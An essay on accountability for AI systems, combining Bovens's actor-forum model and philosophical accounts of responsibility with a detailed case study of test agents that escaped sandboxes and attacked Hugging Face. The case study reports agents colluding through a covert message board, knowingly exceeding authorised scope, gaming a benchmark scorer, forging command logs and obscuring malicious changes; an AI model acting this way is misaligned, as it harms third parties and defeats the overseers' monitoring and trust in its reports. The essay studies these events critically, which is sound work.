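# Accountability for AI systems: who answers for their behaviour, and whether correcting them is enough

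## What accountability is and who stands behind an AI system

Accountability for AI systems concerns who must explain what an artificial intelligence system has done, to whom, and what can happen to them if the explanation is unsatisfactory. The philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists who work on this question do not all mean the same thing by "accountability". Their differences matter most once something has gone wrong and the people who run the system have already fixed it.

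Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to sort its tenants' repair requests. (An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, such as by sending messages or changing records, with little step-by-step direction.) In January the agent closes a request about a broken boiler because it closely resembles one from the flat next door. The tenant, who is eighty, goes nine days without heating and ends up in hospital. The firm that built the agent collects examples of wrongly closed requests, trains the underlying model further on them, and runs tests in which the error almost never recurs. The firm then tells the association that the matter is closed. The tenant's daughter wants to know whether any of this holds anyone to account.

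### An actor, a forum and consequences

Much of the recent writing on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to know whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, but found the word so overused that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between two parties. One of them, the actor, owes the other, the forum, an explanation and a defence of what it has done. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and consequences for the actor may follow. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

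The parts are easiest to see in an ordinary workplace, so suppose a human clerk, not an agent, closed the boiler request. The clerk is the actor, and the clerk's manager, who calls a meeting, is the forum. The clerk's job requires attending. Bovens also allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel bound to come forward. At the meeting the clerk gives an account, explaining that two requests arrived from adjoining flats in nearly the same words and that office rules required staff to merge duplicates. The manager asks whether the clerk looked at the flat numbers or rang the tenant, then judges that the rule was sensible and that skipping the phone call was careless. The consequence is a written warning.

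Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so an actor can be held to account without facing any. That possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen secure redress without any power to punish, and partly because forums sometimes approve of what they find. Consequences include a fine, a dismissal, a ruined reputation and a forum's veto over the actor's decision. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, is stricter about AI and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun lists "updates to AI agent" as a separate stage after the sanction, but concedes that one could sometimes combine the two.

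Bovens's definition excludes transparency and direct steering, which can both pass for accountability. If the housing association published every decision its agent made, that transparency would give a forum material to examine but would not create one. *Transparent to whom*, an article on algorithms in public and private organisations, likewise concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Control is also wider than accountability. A manager can rewrite the rule on duplicates or send the clerk on a course without asking for any explanation, and Bovens classes such direct steering as control alone. Retraining the agent, by itself, looks much like sending the clerk on a course. If a housing regulator had questioned the firm, found fault and ordered the retraining, the same technical change would have been a consequence in Bovens's sense.

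*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) applies this scheme to software. Wieringa gathered 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018, picked out 93 as central, and sorted their arguments under five headings taken from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. The resulting definition describes the account as "networked", with decision makers, developers and users all having a part at different stages of a system's life. Accounting for the agent may therefore take several meetings, with different people answering at each, whereas one may be enough for the clerk.

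### Causation, responsibility, liability and alignment

Finding the cause of a harm does not settle who must answer for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how different disciplines define accountability, repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick. Someone who leaves a bus seat empty between two strangers may be responsible for their eventual marriage, but nobody would ask that person to account for it.

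The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which Kroll (2020) describes in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, is a more expensive case. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed while converting a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The backup was running the same computation and failed too. The guidance software interpreted the resulting bad data as a deviation from course and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off, lost its boosters and destroyed itself. The subroutine had no purpose after liftoff and was still running only in case the launch was briefly delayed. Direct losses came to about $370 million. The inquiry board knew which line of code had caused the failure, but it spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers, and nobody held any individual or team directly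 responsible. Kroll does not think this was necessarily a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was plainly responsible as an organisation, and blaming the whole development effort changed engineering practice.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) says most analyses share at least three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Someone can meet all three without ever having to account to anyone for what happened. But Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can owe an account for harm done by their subordinate, pet or machine without being to blame for it. This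 possibility matters for AI, where some philosophers see a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without moral fault. The housing association might owe the tenant compensation even if every person involved had taken reasonable care. It might also settle the liability without explaining anything, by paying her quickly on condition that she keep quiet.

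Alignment here means training a system to behave as its makers or users intend. It describes the system's behaviour, whereas accountability is a relation between parties. A perfectly aligned agent could carry out a landlord's policy of ignoring elderly tenants, and the landlord might answer to no one for it. A developer whose system behaves badly may still be thoroughly accountable if a regulator can question and penalise them.

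### Judging a character, asking for reasons, holding to account

Moral philosophers were using "accountability" in their own sense before the debate about algorithms. That sense goes back to an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson in the 1990s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. Watson distinguished two things people do when they call someone responsible. They may attribute conduct to the person as an expression of what the person values, which he called attributability. They may also demand certain conduct of the person and respond adversely when the person falls short, which he called accountability. Adverse treatment raises questions of fairness that attribution does not. A man whose brutal childhood left him little chance of learning respect for others may be cruel, but it may still be unfair to blame him in full. Levy, in *The Good,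 the Bad and the Blameworthy*, writes that someone is accountable for an action, in Watson's sense, if it is fair to sanction them for it.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued that a full theory of responsibility needs a third idea between these two, answerability, which is being open to assessment for the reasons one takes to justify one's actions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, answerability the quality of their judgement, and accountability the quality of their regard for others.

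Shoemaker illustrated the difference between answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, Martha hints every year at the anniversary present she wants, but George misses the hints and brings carnations, which she dislikes. She eventually gives up, disappointed. Shoemaker held that this Martha treats George as answerable. In the other story, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Here, in his view, she holds George accountable, because he has violated a basic demand of the marriage and she means to make him suffer for it.

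Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply under the same main title, denies that these are different kinds of responsibility. Suppose that Martha, after years of carnations, loses her temper and tells George what she thinks of them. Smith sees no reason why her outburst should change the kind of responsibility George bears, since he has done exactly what he did before, and concludes that his affairs are simply a worse failing than the carnations. Smith also rejects bare attributability. A woman's obsessive-compulsive disorder may explain very well why she stays indoors, but people do not call her a coward, because they do not think she can be asked to justify staying in.

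This disagreement matters in practice for AI systems. People already describe models as careless or sycophantic, and these descriptions help predict what a model will do. On Smith's view, they do not imply moral responsibility unless the model makes evaluative judgements that it could sensibly be asked to defend. Shoemaker's scheme allows, in principle, that something could qualify for one kind of responsibility and not the others. Neither philosopher was writing about software, and whether any present system qualifies under either account is a separate dispute.

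The philosophers' account of accountability and Bovens's developed separately, but they fit together well. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) combine them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* by asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and using the moral account to help answer. Someone who caused harm through faulty action is almost always a proper actor, and someone who suffered that harm almost always belongs in the forum. By this reasoning, if the firm or the association was at fault, the tenant has a claim to an explanation, though so far the firm has spoken only to its customer.

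### What accountability is for

Bovens found three recurring purposes of accountability in the literature on public bodies. It lets citizens monitor and control those who hold office, it guards against concentrations of power, and it makes organisations learn, since the prospect of having to explain a failure pushes them to look for better ways of working. Bovens also briefly mentions that a public reckoning after a disaster can give victims a chance to voice their grievances and wrongdoers a chance to repent and make amends.

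Writers on AI tend to favour learning. Kun says explicitly that rewards and punishments for past behaviour are tools for steering actors towards good behaviour in future. On that view, retraining the agent has given the daughter most of what she could ask for. But retraining does less for the person who was harmed. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies, drawn from work on public services: redress (providing what the person should have had in the first place), sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee of non-repetition. Retraining contributes to the last of these, but the tenant has received none of the other three. Someone worried chiefly about power would also ask whether the firm could have declined to fix anything and suffered no consequences.

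These aims can also conflict. Bovens warns that heavy controls against corruption may make an organisation too focused on procedure to learn, and Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be called to account become more wary of change and risk. An engineer who fears dismissal has a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Probably no single arrangement could serve all the purposes equally well, so people who rank them differently will keep disagreeing about whether a given response was enough.

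### The word in AI policy

Policy documents rarely state which purpose accountability is meant to serve. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles for AI. Its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* states that organisations and individuals should be accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems, according to their roles and the context. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, and they should manage risks throughout a system's life. The OECD's explanation adds that accountability after a negative outcome implies acting to ensure a better one in the future.

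All of that is useful, and the traceability requirement would help any forum seeking an account. But the principle does not identify a forum or set a consequence for a bad answer. The firm in the boiler case could point to its new training data and good test results and claim in good faith to have done much of what the OECD describes.

Lechterman observes that hardly any two commentators on AI use "accountability" in the same way, and sorts the uses into three. Forensic accountability concerns who should answer for a past wrong. Agent accountability is what a delegate owes to whoever delegated the task. Accountability as a virtue is a constant readiness to accept scrutiny and put things right. Confusing them leads people to argue about different things without realising it, as in arguments about the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to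 the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the firm may report to the housing association every month, as the contract requires, while the tenant has nobody to call.

### The chain behind a system

Even a forum with full powers has to decide whom to call to account. The standard cautionary example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, the causes included software errors, poor testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Bovens and others call this the problem of many hands.

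Many of the people who shape a present-day AI system work for different organisations. The model developer trains the general-purpose model, choosing the training data and the behaviour to reward, and decides who gets access and on what terms. The system builder, in the boiler case the software firm, turns that model into a product by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to tools and databases, and sometimes training it further. Both count as developers in the wider sense of organisations that train a model or build a system on one. The deployer, here the housing association, decides what job the agent does, which records it may change, whether a person checks its work and when to switch it off. The user controls little beyond the request. The tenant wrote the description of her boiler but had no say in which system read it.

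One company may fill several of these roles, and control over a particular failure may be split among the roles. For example, the model may have tended to treat similar texts as duplicates, the firm may never have tested it on adjoining flats, and the association may have let it close heating requests in winter without a human check. The OECD's phrase about roles, context and "ability to act" suggests dividing the duties according to who controlled what, but it gives no method for doing so.

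The same problem arises on a smaller scale within each organisation. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, without working out who did what. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. It can hold any one member responsible for the whole organisation, which is quick but usually unjust. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach, though the problem of many hands makes it difficult.

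The actors in the chain also differ in what they can fix. "Correction" here means any change intended to make a system behave better, and the main kinds are these:

- Retraining: a developer trains the model further on new examples or feedback, which alters the numerical parameters behind its behaviour.
- Rollback: a developer puts an earlier version of the model or product back into use.
- New instructions: the system builder or the deployer rewrites the standing directions that the model receives with each task.
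- Filters: separate software blocks or changes certain inputs and outputs.
- Narrower permissions: the deployer or the system builder removes the agent's access to particular tools, records or funds.
- Human approval: a person must confirm certain actions before the agent can complete them.
- Withdrawal: the developer or the deployer takes the system out of service, for one task or for all of them.

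Retraining usually takes time and depends on a developer, but some other corrections do not. On the day it learned of the boiler, the housing association could have required a member of staff to approve every closed heating request, without help from the firm or knowing why the agent had made the mistake.

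## Giving an account of what an AI system did

Giving an account of how the boiler request came to be closed takes more work than preventing it from happening again. Someone has to establish what the housing association's agent did, what instructions and permissions it had, and why it acted as it did.

In July 2026 two technology companies had to give an account of a much larger failure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next six weeks both companies and a small team of outsiders published accounts of what had happened. The accounts became more detailed, and on some points they changed.

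### The test and the intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary users. It relied on sandboxes to contain them. These were isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, though agents could install software through a package server that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI also had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI did not use them on these tests.

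Between 8 and 13 July, agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, picked up login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and took over parts of the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later analysed the records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model. The rest ran, with reduced safeguards, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also offers to the public.

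Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had found an intruder that appeared to be an autonomous AI system. Despite having more than 17,000 logged events, it did not know whose model was responsible. It told users what it had fixed, apologised for any disruption and reported the incident to law enforcement.

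OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies connected the incidents only when they compared their findings.

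OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that others in the industry were pressing it to say more three days later. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It had recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder over four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI added details on 28 and 29 July and gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 26 August it released its technical report and a summary, and METR published its investigation the same day.

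Some of OpenAI's changes corrected an earlier impression. On 21 July it described the second model involved as a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That description could have led readers to expect the model to go on sale soon, but a week later OpenAI said it was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

The July statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the August report shows that staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the server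 failed on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not realise that agents had been communicating or understand what that meant.

In its August summary, OpenAI wrote that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report that month it wrote that they "could have". OpenAI admits to falling short of a standard only in the summary. A forum able to question OpenAI would probably have asked which it meant.

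### What changed and who paid

OpenAI had already made one correction before the intrusion. After the server failed, OpenAI closed the flaw that agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and another to get onto the internet. The fix was reasonable for the fault the leaders knew about, but nobody had given them an adequate account of the agents' collaboration, so they did nothing to stop it.

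The later corrections went further. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, shut down the family of research models and locked away their weights (numerical parameters). It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in an evaluation or in training by trial and reward. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

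These measures cost OpenAI money and time. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost in the millions by 7 August. But OpenAI presents the pause and the new rules as its own decisions, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review. Bovens would count lost money and a damaged reputation as consequences, but it is less clear that any forum outside the company had the power to demand them.

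The demands made by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, included $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences and the release of the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In its first statement, OpenAI offered Hugging Face access to its restricted programme for security work and help with the investigation. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab, and suspected that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

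### The argument over "went rogue"

Many headlines said the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the phrase in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). In his view, the agent had done what OpenAI asked it to do, by cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

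DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, uses the objection to argue about who should answer. On the evidence then available, DeBardeleben writes, the system had kept pursuing its objective after its containment failed. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, lowered its tendency to refuse and relied on a barrier that failed. DeBardeleben would rather ask how success on a benchmark came to carry real authority over another company's computers than say that the model rebelled, which would make a better-behaved model the natural remedy.

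The transcripts make it hard to accept the factual part of this argument, that the agents were doing what OpenAI asked. METR reports that each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Some stopped working on their own tasks to take part in experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results might help other agents to cheat.

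A few agents declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

These facts fit DeBardeleben's conclusion better than they fit Woodward's description. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, then gave many copies of it tasks that probably had no solution. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but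 the results count against it because they suggest that people could have prevented the attack with tools they already had.

A salesman who breaks into a rival's office to meet a sales target may know that his employer forbids it, but the employer still has to explain the target and why nobody was supervising him. Saying that he "went rogue" leaves out the employer's part, and saying that he "did what he was asked" leaves out that he broke a rule.

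### The records an account needs

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. Each depends on different records.

A log of the system's actions is the obvious starting point, but Hugging Face needed more than one. Its own servers recorded what happened on its side, but the agents had directed the attack from a hijacked machine elsewhere. During its response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them to its own. Much of the recovered material was encrypted, so Hugging Face turned to AI models to decode and analyse it. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2, which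 it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim without the equipment or staff to do that would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI's records were richer because they included the agents' reasoning, but they had gaps. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Most were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated when each action happened and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded from this that it had a little over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the message board.

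METR also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out better forgeries, which would have been harder to spot. Agents also found log files on their own machines that they could edit, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. A log is therefore better evidence when the agent it describes cannot write to it. DeBardeleben similarly recommends that, in AI systems generally, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

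To judge an action, a forum also has to know what instructions the agent had, including any from other agents as well as the original prompt. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The agents had developed rules for holding, vetoing and approving one another's plans, and sometimes used them sensibly. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another refused on ethical grounds. This looks a little like accountability, because agents were giving reasons to other agents, who could reject them. But none of them had any authority to approve an attack on another company, and an investigator who saw only the word "authorization" in a log could easily miss that.

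An account should record permissions separately, because OpenAI gave agents the means to do things it did not intend. It intended most agents to work in isolation, but gave them a shared credential for the package server. In May, agents used that credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents broke a technical barrier to gain administrator access. These events raise different questions: who decided to share the credential in the first case, and who failed to notice an intrusion in the second.

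An account also needs to specify which version of the system was involved. "GPT-5.6 Sol" was the name of a public product, but the agents in the test ran it without its usual filters. A third model, also internal, was involved in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. An outsider trying to reproduce the behaviour would need the right model with the right settings. METR could not do this for the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked two companies, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could query it. OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's researchers could not.

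The boiler case needs the same records on a smaller scale. The daughter's lawyer would want the two repair requests as the tenants wrote them, the agent's instructions about duplicates, a record of who allowed it to close heating requests without a check, and the version of the model in use that January. If the firm overwrote that version when it retrained the agent, nobody can rerun the request to find out what made the difference.

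### Letting outsiders in

When a company is under scrutiny, its records are more useful if someone else can examine them. OpenAI allowed this sooner than it had to, and METR praised its staff for answering questions and supplying more data when asked. Three researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. During the first visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Being able to go back and ask for more evidently improved the account. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the first, and METR substantially expanded and revised its findings.

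OpenAI nevertheless set important limits. It chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and most of the attack on its own network. METR agreed to answer seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

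METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. It says this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A court or regulator with the power to demand documents would not depend on companies inviting it back.

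METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation. According to The Decoder, its outline for such investigations included tracing misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it and checking whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR thought this might take weeks or months. The narrower investigation gives the public a good deal of information about what the agents did but no independent evidence on whether OpenAI's corrections will work, so the public still has to take OpenAI's word for that.

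### Asking the system itself

Asking the model why it did what it did would be much quicker, and a language model will answer almost any question fluently. But it is hard to tell a plausible reason from the operative one, meaning the reason that affected what the system did.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both had trouble with this distinction in July. Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's first statement said much the same. This was a sensible inference, since the agents were taking a test and Hugging Face seemed likely to hold the answers. METR's reading of the transcripts suggests that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how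 they had obtained it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

METR could find this out because the models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Much of it was remarkably frank, with agents planning to fake evidence and writing down why. METR is unsure why they hid their actions but not their reasoning. One suggestion is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may have learned that nobody scores them. If so, the reasoning was useful partly because the agents were not treating it as an account to anyone. If a developer began rewarding or penalising models for their chains of thought, the reasoning might look better without the models behaving any better.

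Agents were less reliable when they wrote for others. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it an innocuous description. METR then asked an AI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to write up the episode, and its account did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. Another Sol agent suggested that this account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either Sol agent was covering for the attacker, but found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. A human investigation would try to avoid such a conflict of interest, but METR had six days to get through more than a thousand enormous transcripts and saw no other practical way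 to do it.

Even completely honest reasoning would leave out some causes of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating became more common during training. Training had reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. An agent might truthfully report that it attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, but have no way of knowing that earlier rewards had made it more likely to choose such a plan. That part of the explanation has to come from the developer's training records.

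OpenAI is now trying to train models to be more forthcoming about broken tasks. It is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for correctly identifying such a task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Unlike a general promise of honesty, testers can check this behaviour, at least on tasks they know to be broken. However, METR notes that it is sometimes difficult to work out whether a weakness can be exploited, which is how impossible tasks ended up in ExploitGym. An agent that has learned to report impossible tasks might also learn to give up on hard ones.

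Training can alter the reasons a model gives. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, tested this on three fairly small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They started with short moral rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset based on online discussions. They trained one version of each model on 2,894 examples that followed the rules, and another on examples that an AI model had rewritten to break them. They tested the original and both trained versions with no special instructions, with instructions that encouraged good conduct, and with instructions that encouraged bad conduct, which made nine conditions for each model.

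The researchers wrote 100 dilemmas. In half, a personal assistant discovers that its user is keeping a secret from a partner and must choose whether to reveal it. In the other half, an administrator learns that favouritism decided an appointment and must choose whether to leak the evidence. The researchers examined the reasons the models gave. Two other AI models scored answers to a separate test set without being told which model had produced them.

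In all three models, training on the rule-breaking examples shifted the usual justification from safety to self-interest. Instructions could suppress this shift, and could also draw out bad conduct from the original models. Some of the altered models still cited safety, saying they were withholding information to set boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues had made keeping the secret the safe choice in the first group of dilemmas, so a model could justify that choice with either a respectable reason or a selfish one. Their definition of misconduct requires a self-interested justification, so whether a model counts as having behaved badly depends heavily on its own explanation.

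Besides differing in their morals, the rule-breaking scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the other training examples and used a vocabulary 3.9 times as large. The researchers found the two sets differed most in self-interest (a Cliff's delta of −0.863, on a scale where −1 and 1 mean complete separation) and hardly at all in emotional tone. Still, some of the change in the models' explanations might come from learning a wordier style.

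Nguyen and colleagues propose treating a model as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons auditors can trace back to its training data, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They accept that the model may invent its reasons after the fact, but argue that holding an actor accountable has always meant judging the explanation it offers, because nobody can observe what goes on inside. This seems to me to overlook that people can check explanations against other evidence. A manager who hears a clerk's explanation can also look at the file and ring the tenant, and will think less of the clerk if the story does not match. The experiment supports keeping models' stated reasons as clues to how someone trained or instructed them. It changes the action and the explanation together, so it cannot show that one produced the other.

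A more direct test is to change one thing at a time. Suppose the boiler agent explains that it closed the tenant's request because an earlier one came from the same flat. The firm could give the January version both requests again, changing only the flat numbers so that they clearly differ. If the agent still closes the second request and gives the same explanation, the flat number was not the reason.

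## Finding someone who can answer

Tests like that might show exactly why the agent closed the boiler request. The tenant's daughter would still need a person or an organisation to answer for it, and the software firm's obvious defence is that nobody told the agent to close the request or expected it to.

### Control and knowledge

Most people accept that kind of defence in ordinary life and do not blame someone for an outcome that the person could neither control nor foresee. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how control and knowledge used to settle who answered for a machine. An operator who follows the manufacturer's manual can predict what the machine will do, and so takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. A man who burns his house down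 with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

The more a system learns, the weaker both conditions become. A programmer who writes every line of a program can read, explain and correct it, but one who trains a neural network on examples cannot read what it has learned and can only test it. If the network keeps learning after delivery, its surroundings also shape its behaviour, and the test results go out of date. Such a network also has to make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error.

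Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal of money. The manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted what it did.

Many current AI systems fit the description less well than the lift does. Developers usually leave a language model's parameters alone between versions, so they can test the same model that customers will use. The day-to-day changes are in the material around the model, such as its instructions, the records it reads and any notes it saves.

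People can also lack knowledge for reasons unrelated to learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who used software to score defendants' risk of reoffending without fully understanding how it worked, partly because the method was a trade secret. A company that keeps its method secret has little basis for claiming that nobody could have known.

### Two arguments for a gap

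Matthias concludes that learning machines open a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's action unless they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Machines that learn in use will sometimes do harm that neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted or prevented.
3. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
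4. So there will be a growing number of harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Some losses are already nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The public bears the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common, including in lifts and hospitals.

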